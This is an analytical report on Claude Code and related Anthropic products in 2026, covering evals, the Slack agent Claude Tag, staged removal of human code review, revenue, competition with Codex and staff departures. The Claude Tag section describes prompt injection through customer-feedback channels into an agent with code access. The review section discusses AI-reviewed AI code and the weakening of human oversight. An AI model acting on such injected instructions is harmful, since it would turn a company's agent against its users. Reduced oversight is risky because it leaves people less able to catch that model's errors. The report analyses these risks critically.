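These tests measure the effects of some instructions better than others. In the capability evals, a program passes its tests whether it has one comment or fifty, so pass rates are of little use for judging the old comment rule. Real requests are also vaguer than the complete task descriptions in these evals, and standing instructions matter most when the user has said very little. "No measurable loss" on coding evals is good evidence that Claude could still write working code with the shorter prompt, but weaker evidence that users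 would like the results as much.

The team was building behavioural evals to cover this gap. It ranked users' complaints by importance and wrote a test for each in that order. These tests help prevent old problems from returning, but if a shorter prompt causes a new kind of annoyance, some users will encounter it before the team has a test for it. Wu acknowledged that coverage was incomplete, and she admitted while describing the tests that she was not completely confident in prompt changes.

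Other companies may be even less able than Anthropic to tell reliably whether deleting old instructions has made their agents worse. Anthropic encouraged users to shorten their own CLAUDE.md files and skills, and added a command, `/doctor`, to help. When an audience member at the July talk asked for tools to build evals, Wu said that the main obstacle was skill, because customers take a long time to write good evals.

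### Claude Tag

On 23 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Tag, an agent that a team shares in Slack, as a beta for customers on the Team and Enterprise plans. A user types @Claude followed by a request, and Claude divides the job into stages, works through them and posts the result in the same thread. Fortune (2026) compared Claude Tag to a virtual employee, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) presented it as the beginning of an evolution of Claude Code.

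Everyone in a channel uses the same Claude and can see its work, so one person can continue a job that another started. Wu told Willison that for a new Cowork feature, she might ask Claude Tag for a first version and a recording of it in use. A designer would then request changes in the thread, and an engineer would finish the feature and release it. Her team was still working out the etiquette for several people steering one session. Shihipar thought working in public improved people's requests, because colleagues could learn from one another.

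Claude Tag also keeps a shared memory in a text file for each channel. If someone tells it to investigate outages but ignore warnings, it saves that instruction for the whole team. Administrators can read, edit and delete these memories, and a private legal channel's memory, for example, stays separate from an engineering channel's. Shihipar said his team was always experimenting with memory because the right design was often unintuitive.

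The biggest change from Claude Code is that Claude Tag can start work without a new request. A team can tell it to watch a channel for bug reports, write a fix for each one and alert the engineer who last changed the affected code. When its "ambient" setting is on, it also passes on information people may need and follows up on unresolved threads that have gone quiet. *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) explains that it uses the context, its memory and any standing instructions to decide when to join a conversation. Anthropic's staff use it for tasks such as legal review and weekly reports on product issues. Shihipar said that people in marketing ask it about new features, and it can read the code, try the feature and send them a recording.

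A shared agent is useful because many people can direct it, but this also makes it easier to attack. If Claude Tag reads a channel where customers post feedback, anyone who submits feedback can write instructions that the agent will read, and the agent may have access to the company's code. Shihipar said auto mode made Claude Tag safe enough to work, and he warned companies against building their own Slack agents. Because Claude Tag relies on auto mode, it inherits auto mode's errors. Auto mode's classifier compares each action with what the user asked for, which is probably harder to determine when three people have given instructions in one thread.

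Companies can give Claude Tag its own credentials to distinguish its actions from those of employees. They can also limit its spending and view a log of its work. Wu said it performs best when most of a company's channels are public, because it can search them all for context. This suits Anthropic, where staff work largely in public channels, better than a company that has good reasons to keep departments apart.

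### What the 65 percent counts

Anthropic said at launch that its internal version of Claude Tag created 65 percent of its product team's code. About a week later, Wu told Willison that it landed 65 percent of the product engineering team's pull requests, meaning those changes were added to the codebase. These are different measures, and Wu's is probably the accurate one because she repeated it when Willison asked her to clarify.

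Pull requests vary greatly in size. For example, a team might merge 20 in a week, of which 13 are 10-line bug fixes written by Claude Tag and seven are 300-line features that engineers built with Claude Code. Claude Tag would then account for 65 percent of the pull requests but only about 6 percent of the lines (130 of 2,230). The real split may be less extreme, but Wu said Claude Code was still the best place for the most complex tasks, while Claude Tag could pick up routine bug reports.

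The figure also doesn't measure how much human effort went into each change, how many changes were useful, how many caused problems later, or how much time the team saved. Wu's imagined Cowork feature, for example, might count as one pull request by Claude Tag even though a product manager, a designer and an engineer contributed to it. An agent that responds to every bug report may also produce many small fixes that nobody would otherwise have made, which could raise its share of pull requests without it taking over any work engineers used to do.

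Wu's 65 percent figure covers one team and one way of using Claude, so it also isn't the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes. More than a year before Claude Tag came out, Cherny told Latent Space that Claude had written around 80 percent of Claude Code. Wu's number is lower only because it leaves out changes people made with Claude Code. Cherny said in his Station F talk that he hadn't written a line of code himself since November. Claude's total share on the product team was therefore almost certainly well above 65 percent by mid-2026, and some of Claude Tag's pull requests probably replaced ones engineers would have made with Claude Code.

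### Withdrawing human reviewers in stages

If Claude Tag can write a fix for every bug report, the time people spend reviewing those fixes soon becomes the main limit. Wu said the team was trying to reach a point where "humans don't need to be in the loop". It had been working toward that for more than six months and hadn't finished.

At first, a person reviewed every change. By October 2025, Claude was reviewing changes before the human reviewer did. Cherny had built a version for his own use that started several subagents at once. One checked the code's style, another studied the project's history and another looked for obvious bugs. These subagents also raised false alarms, so he used five more to look for flaws in their findings. In April 2026, Anthropic opened a similar service, `/ultrareview`, to customers.

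The team then compared the automatic reviewer's results for particular files and stopped requiring human review of changes to those where it was catching "100% of the issues". When a change caused an incident, the team found the pull request responsible, improved the reviewer until it would have caught the fault, and added the pull request to an eval set. Later versions of the reviewer had to catch the same fault.

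By July 2026, Claude was reviewing more and more changes to the outer layers of each product on its own, but the owner still had to approve critical changes to the core, including the system prompt. A bad sentence in that prompt affects every session. For complicated changes elsewhere, engineers sometimes prepared an explanation to help colleagues review them. Automatic tests also ran, and Claude could test a change by operating a copy of Claude Code.

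Ending human review for one group of files at a time is much safer than ending it everywhere at once. But "100% of the issues" can only mean known issues. If the automatic reviewer caught all 30 known problems in a set of files, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 10 percent. Wu gave no counts, so the evidence for each set of files may have been stronger or weaker. Once people stop reviewing those files, the team has fewer chances to discover what the automatic reviewer misses and learns mostly from incidents, which reveal crashes much sooner than code that works but will be hard to maintain.

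Claude also writes most of the code that it reviews, so the author and the reviewer may miss the same mistakes. For a bug in the outer layers, Claude Tag could now read the report, write the fix and have another copy of Claude review it without any person reading the code. Human review was imperfect too, and two layers of it had failed to stop the accidental release of Claude Code's source earlier that year. A fair test would compare Claude's reviews with those that busy colleagues would actually have done. Anthropic later published such a comparison for auto mode, but it hasn't published one for this change.

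### A forecast, and the merger of chat and Cowork

Before Claude Tag came out, Wu predicted that Claude would learn what people work on and then set up "some of these automations for you". She was speaking to TechCrunch at Anthropic's developer conference in May 2026, in an interview reported in NDTV's *In The Future, AI Will Anticipate Your Needs Before You Know Them*. She expected people to need enough expertise to supervise agents and recognise their mistakes.

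Claude Tag achieved part of this a month later. It could follow up on work unasked, but only in channels where administrators had given it access, and its most proactive behaviour was off by default. Noticing someone's routine and automating it without instruction would go further. In October, Anthropic opened a preview of Claude Duet, a separate app built around a proactive agent. Wu was leading the development of products that would help make her forecast true, so it was a fairly safe one.

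Anthropic was also making it easier to choose between its products for non-programmers. On 7 July, it began to bring Cowork to the web and mobile phones, and gave Cowork and the ordinary Claude chat a shared home for projects (Anthropic, *Release notes*, 2026). Cowork could now run on Anthropic's machines and continue after the user closed their laptop. Heath (2026), in *Anthropic gets closer to an AI super app*, thought this was the real advance, and saw the merger of Cowork and chat as a step toward one app with a coding agent's power and a chatbot's simplicity.

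On 25 August, Claude chat and Cowork began to share a memory. It was on by default for Free, Pro and Max users, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*, but left out subjects such as health and politics unless the user chose to include them. On 16 September, Anthropic began gradually releasing an update to Pro and Max users that made everything in Cowork available from any conversation, so they could ask a quick question or request a full presentation without first choosing a product.

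The merger addressed one of the product overlaps Wu had admitted to in April, though Claude Code stayed outside the shared memory. Her part in the merger is unclear. She was responsible for Cowork, but the chat product was not among her listed responsibilities, and Anthropic's announcements don't identify who made the decision.

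## Revenue, usage limits and competition from Codex, 2025 to October 2026

By the time Anthropic merged Cowork with chat in September 2026, it was taking in more revenue in an average week than in the first half of 2025. Claude Code's share of that revenue is harder to estimate, because Anthropic last published a revenue figure for the product in February.

### From $2.5 billion in February to the prospectus

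Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude Code's run-rate revenue had passed $2.5 billion, more than double its level at the start of the year. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so Claude Code was bringing in roughly $210 million a month. Weekly users had also doubled since January, and business subscriptions had quadrupled, according to ifeng's *OpenAI挖走Claude Code核心操盘手！前产品负责人Cat Wu正式加盟* (2026). These growth rates don't show how many people used the product.

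Anthropic's total revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was about $4.7 billion, or nearly $1.6 billion a month. On that basis, Claude Code accounted for around 13 percent of the company's revenue that winter. This is a rough estimate because Claude Code's revenue and the company's total were both rising quickly during the quarter.

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for a planned share listing. As TMTPost noted, the filing has no newer revenue figure for Claude Code, but it splits the company's income by how customers pay. Usage-based charges brought in $13.1 billion in the first half of 2026 and subscriptions $3.2 billion, according to WallstreetCN's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, a Chinese analysis of the prospectus. Both figures include revenue from Claude Code and from other products, so neither shows how much Claude Code earned.

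Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that Claude Code "shifted the market's understanding of what an AI system could do" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). It also wrote that Cowork, the second product in Wu's remit, had spread faster than Claude Code did at the same age. But Cowork had an easier start, because Claude Code began as an experiment at a company with few large customers. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 over the past year, up from about 950 a year earlier.

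Better models may explain the surge early in the year more than changes to either product. Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, dates the change to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.1. Each was a modest improvement on its predecessor, but Willison thinks they made Claude Code and Codex, which had often made mistakes, reliable enough for everyday work.

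Claude Code's weekly users doubled within a few months of those releases, and Codex's grew more than sixfold between February and June 2026. Wu's team can't have caused Codex's growth, so something the two products had in common probably explains much of the growth in both. The team's earlier work on Claude Code still mattered, because developers who wanted to use Opus 4.5 as an agent in November 2025 already had a finished harness.

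### The top 5 percent

According to Anthropic, people on the Claude Enterprise plan who didn't use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter of 2026. The top 5 percent of Claude Code users on the plan spent about 20 times as much, or up to roughly $1,500 a month.

Readers can easily misread this as meaning that Claude Code multiplies a customer's spending by 20. The opening summary of WallstreetCN's article nearly makes this mistake by omitting "top 5 percent" and applying the ratio to everyone on the plan who uses Claude Code. The body of the article gives the figure correctly.

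The comparison is between the top 5 percent of Claude Code users and the average person without it. Suppose a company has 100 Claude Code users, of whom five spend $1,500 a month and the other 95 spend $70 each. Their average is then about $142, less than twice the $75 average for people without Claude Code, and most of them spend less than $75. If the other 95 spend $300 each, the average is $360, nearly five times the $75. Anthropic's figure is compatible with either case. The top 5 percent of people without Claude Code presumably also spend far more than $75.

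Comparing the two averages would be fairer but still wouldn't show that Claude Code caused the difference. Companies give Claude Code mainly to software engineers, who have long tasks to delegate. A lawyer who asks Claude two questions a day would probably not start spending like an engineer after installing it. Without Claude Code, some of those engineers would still have spent heavily on Claude through another coding tool, such as Cursor. A company could learn more by giving Claude Code to a randomly chosen half of its teams and comparing the two halves' bills after a few months.

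Anthropic's net revenue retention, which divides existing customers' current spending by what they spent a year earlier, is somewhat better evidence that customers expand their use. Anthropic reported about 900 percent, meaning these customers were spending about nine times as much. It excluded individual Pro and Max subscribers on the grounds that people paying a fixed price can't show that kind of growth. Each customer is compared with its own past spending, which avoids the problem of comparing lawyers with engineers. But the figure covers everything Anthropic sells, in a year when its models improved a great deal.

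### Why agents strain a flat price

A fixed monthly price works when light users' fees cover the cost of serving heavy users. In an ordinary chat, a person's reading and typing speed limits how much they use, but an agent can keep working after its user has left.

Long sessions also cost disproportionately more than short ones, because Claude Code sends the model the conversation so far at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 on the first turn, 2,000 on the second and so on, for a total of 55,000 over ten turns and about 5 million over 100. The job with ten times as many turns therefore makes the model read about 92 times as much text. In practice, Claude Code reduces this difference by reusing stored text and summarising old messages, but does not eliminate it.

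Users then began to run several agents at once. Wu told Ars Technica in May 2026 that people had perhaps one agent the year before and gradually moved to six terminal tabs. She was explaining why her own team was drifting from the terminal to the desktop app, though she still called the terminal the product's "center of gravity". One subscriber could now create as much demand for Anthropic's computing capacity as six had before.

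At Wu's early figure of $6 a day, a developer on a $20 subscription would use about $120 worth of tokens a month at list prices, though Anthropic's own costs may be lower. Someone running six agents all day could use many times more for the same $20.

### Limits in a shortage

Anthropic limits subscribers' usage, and in the spring of 2026 those limits became a major complaint. Demand had exceeded the company's computing capacity. "We tried to plan very well for a world of 10x growth per year," Amodei said at the company's developer conference in May, but Anthropic had seen 80x.

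Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times its revenue in the same months of 2025, so Amodei can't have meant revenue over the preceding year. He may have been extrapolating from a few months of very fast growth, or counting tokens. Token use could easily have grown faster than revenue, since people were moving from chats to groups of agents and many of them paid a flat price.

During the shortage, Anthropic tried stricter limits at peak hours and tested removing Claude Code from its cheaper subscription plan. Peak-hour limits restrict developers who work when everyone else does, but hardly affect people who leave agents running overnight. Removing Claude Code from the cheaper plan would have shut out heavy users but also many light ones, including newcomers who wanted to try it.

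In May, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's limits on the Pro and Max plans and announced a deal to buy computing power from SpaceX. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that Anthropic's payments to SpaceX were due to reach $3.1 billion a month, up from the $1.25 billion SpaceX disclosed in the spring.

Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third, turning an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It also cited $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, the business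 still made money, but its margin fell from 19 to 15 percent. Anthropic therefore had to choose between limiting subscribers' usage and paying a premium to serve them, and over the summer it paid the premium.

WallstreetCN attributes Anthropic's treatment of individual users to the small share of revenue they bring in. Subscriptions make up about 20 percent of revenue, and that share includes the Team and Enterprise plans, so individuals account for less. Anthropic books the computing power for its free users as a sales and marketing expense. The article argues that when capacity is scarce, a company in this position will give it to business customers running agents.

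The argument is persuasive about incentives in any given month, but it leaves out how Anthropic wins those businesses. According to the same article, free access is meant to form habits, and developers who like a tool press their employers to buy it. Claude Code had spread this way at Ramp, through one enthusiastic engineer. Limits that drive away an engineer like that could cost Anthropic a large contract later, and the loss would not appear in its subscription revenue. Anthropic listed changing usage limits among the risks in its prospectus.

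Wu worked on pricing and capacity planning, so she probably had some part in these decisions, but it is unclear how much say she had over the size of the limits.

### Companies start to watch their bills

Companies paying by usage rarely ran into the limits that subscribers faced, but their bills had no built-in cap. According to Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, the two companies moved large customers from deep discounts to standard API prices in the spring of 2026. Both had also released new models at higher prices in April.

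Willison suspected the companies felt able to do this because coding agents had finally given them a product businesses would pay a lot for. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users that February, but only 50 million paid for a subscription. A subscriber who pays $10 or $20 a month is worth far less to OpenAI or Anthropic than an engineer whose employer pays for every token.

By June some of those employers were objecting. A consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) repeats the anecdote without naming the client. The story is somewhat doubtful because that sum is about an eighth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter, which was about $3.9 billion. The prospectus doesn't rule it out, since Anthropic's five largest customers together accounted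 for about a quarter of its revenue over nine months, or more than $8 billion.

Matt Rogers, who runs the start-up Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential". Anthropic was more exposed to this than most of its rivals. Many of its customers pay by usage, without multi-year commitments, and can cut their use of Claude Code within a week, while Anthropic's own contracts for computing power run for years and include minimum payments.

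Until then, though, Anthropic had been gaining business customers faster than it lost them. In April 2026 it passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from Ramp on its own clients' spending. Ramp's clients aren't a random sample of companies, and in a count of customers, a firm with five subscriptions counts as much as one with 5,000.

### Were developers leaving for Codex?

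A few weeks later, TickerTrends, which sells data on consumer and business trends, claimed that developers were switching from Claude Code to Codex. In *OpenAI Codex Surpasses Claude Code in Downloads Following April 30 Inflection*, it reported that Codex had 86.1 million downloads in the week ending 3 May, up 1,397 percent from the previous week, while Claude Code had 7.2 million, down 38 percent. TickerTrends attributed the jump to a new version of Codex, which let users give the agent a goal that it kept pursuing across sessions.

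Going by the percentages, Codex had about 5.8 million downloads a week earlier and Claude Code had about 11.6 million. Codex would have gone from half as many downloads as Claude Code to 12 times as many in seven days.

Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a tool, and the Codex total is clearly too high to be a count of users. On 2 June, OpenAI reported just over 5 million weekly Codex users in *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). Even if all of them had been using Codex a month earlier, each would have had to download it 17 times in a week to produce that total. Automated systems probably account for most of the downloads, since a server that tests software may download the same program on every run. A change in how OpenAI packaged Codex could also have suddenly multiplied the count. The fall in Claude Code's downloads is less extreme and could reflect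 some real loss of interest, but downloads are an unreliable measure of its use too.

Anthropic's revenue doesn't show that customers left in large numbers that spring either. It rose 144 percent in the second quarter, which includes the week of the supposed reversal and the two months after it. Revenue would lag behind departures if customers had annual contracts or moved their teams gradually, so the increase is better evidence against a sudden loss of customers than against a slow one.

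OpenAI's own user figures are more informative. The company reported 1.6 million Codex users in early March (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*). By June there were more than 5 million a week. About a fifth of them were analysts, marketers and other office workers, a group growing more than three times as fast as developers. That leaves roughly 4 million developers, which is still a big increase in three months. TMTPost gives a figure of over 35 million a week for 29 September, but this combines Codex with ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks, so it doesn't show how many people were using Codex to write software.

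Comparable figures for Anthropic are not available. WallstreetCN searched the prospectus for numbers of daily users, monthly users and paying subscribers and found none. Codex's growth also did not necessarily mean that Claude Code was losing users, since many developers were trying a coding agent for the first time in 2026, and many of them used both.

Public code allows a comparison of Claude Code and Codex that doesn't rely on either company. Both agents can leave a marker on the work they submit to GitHub, and the research firm Amplifying counts these markers. In August 2026, Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* attributed to Claude Code 77 percent of the 136.1 million pieces of public work it counted from coding agents. That percentage exaggerates Claude Code's lead, because Amplifying counts Codex's work by pull requests and that of some other agents by commits, the saved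 changes that make up a pull request. A single pull request may contain dozens of commits.

A later count used the same unit, pull requests, for both tools. In the week of 23 November, Amplifying (2026) found 1.9 million with Claude Code's marker and 286,000 with Codex's, a ratio of nearly seven to one. Claude Code's true total is higher because a common way of merging changes removes its markers. But companies do most of their work in private repositories that Amplifying can't see, and Codex may have a larger share there.

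These counts also grew too fast for new users alone to explain the increase. Claude Code's markers rose about a hundredfold, from 18,800 a week the previous December to 1.9 million, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was only about 12 times what it had been a year before. Each user was probably submitting far more pull requests, and a larger share of them may have carried the marker. The figures are good evidence that Claude Code's use in public projects had not collapsed by November, but it is hard to tell from them how many developers had added Codex or switched to it.

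### The slower third quarter

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed over the summer but remained strong. Revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, up 47 percent from $11.6 billion in the second, when it had grown 144 percent. The larger base doesn't fully explain the slowdown, because Anthropic also added less revenue in dollars, about $5.4 billion compared with $6.9 billion the quarter before. Revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.24 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026).

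Lower prices explain a little of it. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Adding that back would bring growth to about 52 percent. The cuts may also have brought in extra business, so their net effect could be smaller. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic says lowered customers' cost per task by about 40 percent, came out in September, too late to have much effect. It will matter more later, because a customer paying 40 percent less per task has to run two-thirds more tasks for Anthropic to earn the same revenue.

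Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, argues that growth slows as the "coding era" ends. He also warns that the 80 percent of revenue from usage-based customers is exposed to falling token prices. The warning about prices is sound, given what Anthropic disclosed a few days later. There is less evidence that coding is ending as a source of growth, since agents are submitting more public code than ever. Growth could still have slowed if most of the companies eager for a coding agent had already bought one.

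In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) believes Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI because people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra model impressed them. He adds that some customers had trouble with Claude Fable's data-retention terms, and mentions claims that use falls in the summer. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

His explanation would account for the slowdown without any failure by the Claude Code team. Willison also attributed the previous winter's growth in both products to better models. It is less clear whether the model or the harness caused the cancellations that spring. Developers can change coding agents easily, since the code stays in the same folder and an instruction file like CLAUDE.md takes minutes to copy. That made Claude Code unusually sensitive to whose model was better that month, whatever its product team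 did.

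## The departure and the Claude Code team afterwards, October to December 2026

Wu's last day at Anthropic was Friday, 30 October 2026, four days after the company filed its prospectus. She announced on X on 3 November that she had left, and on 4 November that she was joining OpenAI.

Many reports give later dates because much of the detailed coverage is Chinese, and Beijing is 16 hours ahead of California in winter. Sina Finance's *前Anthropic Claude Code产品负责人吴凯特* (2026), a one-line news flash about the OpenAI job, appeared at 09:13 on 5 November in Beijing, which was the afternoon of 4 November in San Francisco. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *Anthropic Claude Code一姐離職 過檔OpenAI* dates the farewell to 4 November for the same reason. The time difference doesn't explain Wang's version, in which Wu wrote that Friday would be her last day. That would be 6 November, two days after she publicly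 took a job with a rival. Wang probably misread the tense, since the Hong Kong paper and ifeng's technology desk both report that she had already left.

### The farewell and the new job

In her farewell, Wu said people had come to trust Claude Code with much more. At first they approved most actions by hand and used it mainly to answer questions and write tests. By the time she left, they were using it to carry out large code migrations and build new products. She also retold how she had spent tens of hours getting the prototype to build a training environment, an experience that led her to join the team.

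Someone asked in the replies whether she would now take her six months off. She answered "Post agi!", meaning after artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. She announced her new job a day later, and Wang took the joke as a hint about the job.

According to ifeng, her second post praised OpenAI for showing that scaling up AI works, for bringing it to more than a billion people and for treating good products as central to its mission. She wanted to build agents that help individuals and teams while leaving users in control, a goal that could also describe Claude Tag and auto mode.

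OpenAI confirmed the hire to Business Insider, and ifeng's technology desk relayed the report. Wu leads product management for core products and reports to Thibault Sottiaux, who welcomed her on X with the nickname "CatGPT". She works with Nick Turley on business products and with Ashley Alexander on consumer products.

Her unit came out of a reorganisation in May 2026. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took permanent charge of product strategy and put ChatGPT, Codex and the developer API into one organisation. He told staff in a memo that he wanted "one unified agentic experience for all". Sottiaux, who had built up Codex, became head of core product and platform, and Turley moved from running ChatGPT to another role.

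It is less certain which of these products Wu manages. ifanr's *Claude Code 灵魂人物，开始反思 Vibe Coding 的未来了* (2026) reports that she directly runs ChatGPT, Codex and the API. However, TMTPost noted on 5 November that OpenAI had not disclosed which products she would be responsible for, so ifanr may have inferred this from the scope of Sottiaux's unit.

OpenAI had overlapping products, a problem Wu knew from Anthropic, which had merged Cowork with chat in September to reduce the overlap between them. Around the end of October, OpenAI announced that from December, Plus, Pro and Business subscribers would have a single token allowance for advanced features in ChatGPT and Codex. It also told some users that it would soon test combining Chat with Work, its agent for office tasks. OpenAI made both plans public before it announced Wu's hire, so if the combined product does well, that won't by itself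 be evidence of her influence.

### The other departures

Anthony Morris, who created Claude Code's desktop app, left on 23 October. He wrote that leaving his friends, the product and the company's mission was the hardest decision of his career, and joked that he finally had time to play *GTA 6*. In mid-October he was still answering users' comments on the app and promising improvements.

Thariq Shihipar announced his own exit the next day. He wrote that Claude Code had grown far beyond what he had imagined and that he wanted to rest before starting anything new. He also recommended following several members of the Claude Code team, including Cherny and Wu. Ten days later, Wu announced that she had left too. Shihipar's recommendation suggests that the two had not arranged to leave together, though he may have known of her plans.

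Yuntoutiao's *Claude Code 大牛 Thariq 跳槽 OpenAI* (2026) reported his move to OpenAI on the morning of 26 November in Beijing, which was still 25 November in the United States. The evidence for the other moves varies:

| Person | Work at Anthropic | Left | Destination | Evidence for the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony Morris | Created Claude Code's desktop app | 23 October | Reportedly OpenAI | A leaker's post on 18 November; Morris had not announced it by 27 November |
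| Thariq Shihipar | Engineer who designed tools and how the agent interacts with users | 24 October | OpenAI | His own announcement |
| Austin Lau | First growth-marketing employee; promoted Claude Code to developers | Date not reported | OpenAI, on the Codex growth team | His own announcement, according to ifanr |
| Jenny Wen | Design lead for Claude and Cowork | Between June and early November | Not reported | None |

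News outlets counted the losses differently. TMTPost wrote that three key people had left in two weeks: Morris, Shihipar and Wu. Wang added Wen and counted four since June. ifanr also counted four, but included Lau instead of Wen, and concluded that OpenAI had acquired a ready-made Claude Code team.

That conclusion goes too far. The report of Morris's move relied on a leaker who posts as Arfur Grok, and Lau's job was to market the product. Only Wu and Shihipar had worked on the product itself and also announced that they were joining OpenAI. Both are important, but Claude Code already had around ten engineers in July 2025, when it was a much smaller business.

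Anthropic was also hiring senior people from its rivals. *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists co-founders of OpenAI and xAI, as well as Microsoft's president of AI platform, among those who joined by July. These hires make it harder to argue that talented people were simply leaving Anthropic, but they did little to replace someone who knew the desktop app's code.

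### Motives and the share listing

Wu, Shihipar and Morris all spoke well of Anthropic as they left, and none gave a specific reason for going. TMTPost noted that there was no public information on whether OpenAI had approached Wu, how long the two sides had talked or what it would pay her. ifeng used a headline saying that OpenAI had "poached" her, but nobody involved has confirmed this.

Shihipar came closest to discussing his motives. After he announced his move, an X user told him that anyone who really believed in safe AI would have stayed, and that he had gone for the money. Shihipar replied that he believed in a race to the top, in which competing companies push one another to do better, and that nobody would benefit if one company dominated. His reply explains why he thinks working for a rival is compatible with his beliefs, but not how much pay influenced his decision.

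The timing led to a lot of speculation because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. TMTPost asked in a heading whether the people leaving no longer wanted the money. Wu said that the timing of share sales had not affected her decision. Her statement is the only direct evidence, though someone who had taken the timing into account might well have said the same. Employees who leave a company usually keep the shares they have already earned, so leaving just before a listing doesn't necessarily mean giving up a large sum. The number of shares Wu held and the terms she held them on are not public.

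Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November at an offer price of $83 a share. The shares reached $115.10 that day and closed at about $97, up 17 percent. On 24 November, the fourth day of trading, they closed at $81.91, slightly below the offer price.

ifanr presented the fall and the departures together as a run of bad luck for Anthropic, but the dates give little reason to think that one caused the other. Investors who paid $83 could have read about Wu's move two weeks before. The rumour about Morris was also out by then, and Shihipar didn't announce his move until the day after the shares closed below $83.

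ifanr itself offers a more ordinary explanation, which is that the market's mood had worsened and the shares had lost one source of support. The banks that run a listing usually sell some extra shares at the start. If the price then falls, they can buy those shares back on the market, which helps to hold it up. Morgan Stanley had used its option to get the extra shares from Anthropic early on, so it no longer needed to buy any back.

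### Who took over

Cherny stayed at Anthropic. TechCrunch had reported in May that people called him and Wu the company's "Batman and Robin", with Wu handling product direction and Cherny the engineering. They described a less clear division themselves, and Wu had repeatedly called Cherny the product visionary. If she was right, the person most responsible for deciding what Claude Code should become was still there in November.

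It is less clear who took over Wu's own work. The report from ifeng's technology desk quotes OpenAI's account of her new role but has no comment from Anthropic. Neither that report nor ifanr's longer article three weeks later names a successor.

Anthropic could have divided the job, because other product groups already handled much of the related work and engineers could release small features with almost no help from a product manager.

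The decisions that required saying no would be harder to divide among several managers. Wu's team had sometimes released two versions of the same idea, and this could easily get worse, since each manager would have a reason to defend the version their own group had built. Wu had also spent much of her time getting other departments to agree on a plan. Cherny had the standing to do that, but it would take time away from his engineering work.

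### Claude Code's releases before and after

Anthropic publishes a changelog that lists what changed in each version of Claude Code. If Wu's exit disrupted the team immediately, the entries from 31 October to 5 December might differ from those of the previous 36 days.

The last part of a version number normally goes up with each release, so version numbers allow a rough comparison. Anthropic's *Changelog* had reached 2.1.251 by 29 August. PaPoo's *Claude Codeの更新履歴が示す、ツールとしての成熟* (2026), a Japanese article about the changelog, dates version 2.1.277 to 18 September. Later dates come from articles on a Japanese site that tracks each version, such as oaoage's *Claude Code v2.1.334* (2026).

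| Version | Date | Increase since the previous row | Days | Increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1.251 | By 29 August | | | |
| 2.1.277 | 18 September | 26 | About 20 | About 1.3 |
| 2.1.323 | 12 November | 46 | 55 | 0.8 |
| 2.1.334 | 1 December | 11 | 19 | 0.6 |

None of these dates falls on 30 October, Wu's last day, so the counts for the two periods have to be estimated. If the 46 numbers between 18 September and 12 November were spread evenly, about 30 fell in the 36 days up to her last day and about 11 between then and 12 November. Another 11 followed by 1 December, bringing the second period's total to about 22 with four days left.

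The pace of releases had started to fall before Wu left, so the drop from 30 to 22 does not mark the start of the slowdown. At the late-summer rate of about 1.3 a day, the version number would have passed 2.1.330 by 30 October, but Claude Code had reached only 2.1.323 almost two weeks later. The slowdown probably also began before Morris and Shihipar left.

Thanksgiving also affects the comparison, since it fell on 26 November, in the middle of a six-day gap between versions 2.1.332 and 2.1.334. Version numbers also overstate the number of releases, since oaoage's list has no entry for 2.1.322 or 2.1.324. If Anthropic skipped more numbers in one period than in the other, the estimates would differ even if the team had released updates equally often.

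Counting releases also treats trivial and important changes alike. Version 2.1.334 added a search box for users with more than 25 models to choose from, and changed when Claude Code summarises long conversations. Many current models can take in a million tokens at once, but by default Claude Code now replaces older messages with a summary at around 400,000. Anthropic was introducing this gradually for most users. Long sessions should become cheaper, but Claude may lose the details of early instructions sooner. This change will probably affect far more people than the search box.

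Several of November's changes tightened permissions. On 13 November, shell commands inside the sandbox began to prompt for permission by default, although the sandbox was originally built partly to avoid such prompts. Three days later, the sandbox could no longer write to parts of the user's home folder, and on 17 November auto mode became stricter.

These changes do not clearly mark a retreat from Wu's goal of zero prompts after she left. On 19 November Anthropic also made auto mode the default for more of its models in the cloud, which served that goal. It had also been closing gaps in the permission system during her tenure. The August changelog, for example, lists a fix for a fault that let Claude read or write outside an approved folder if someone swapped a link after the permission check.

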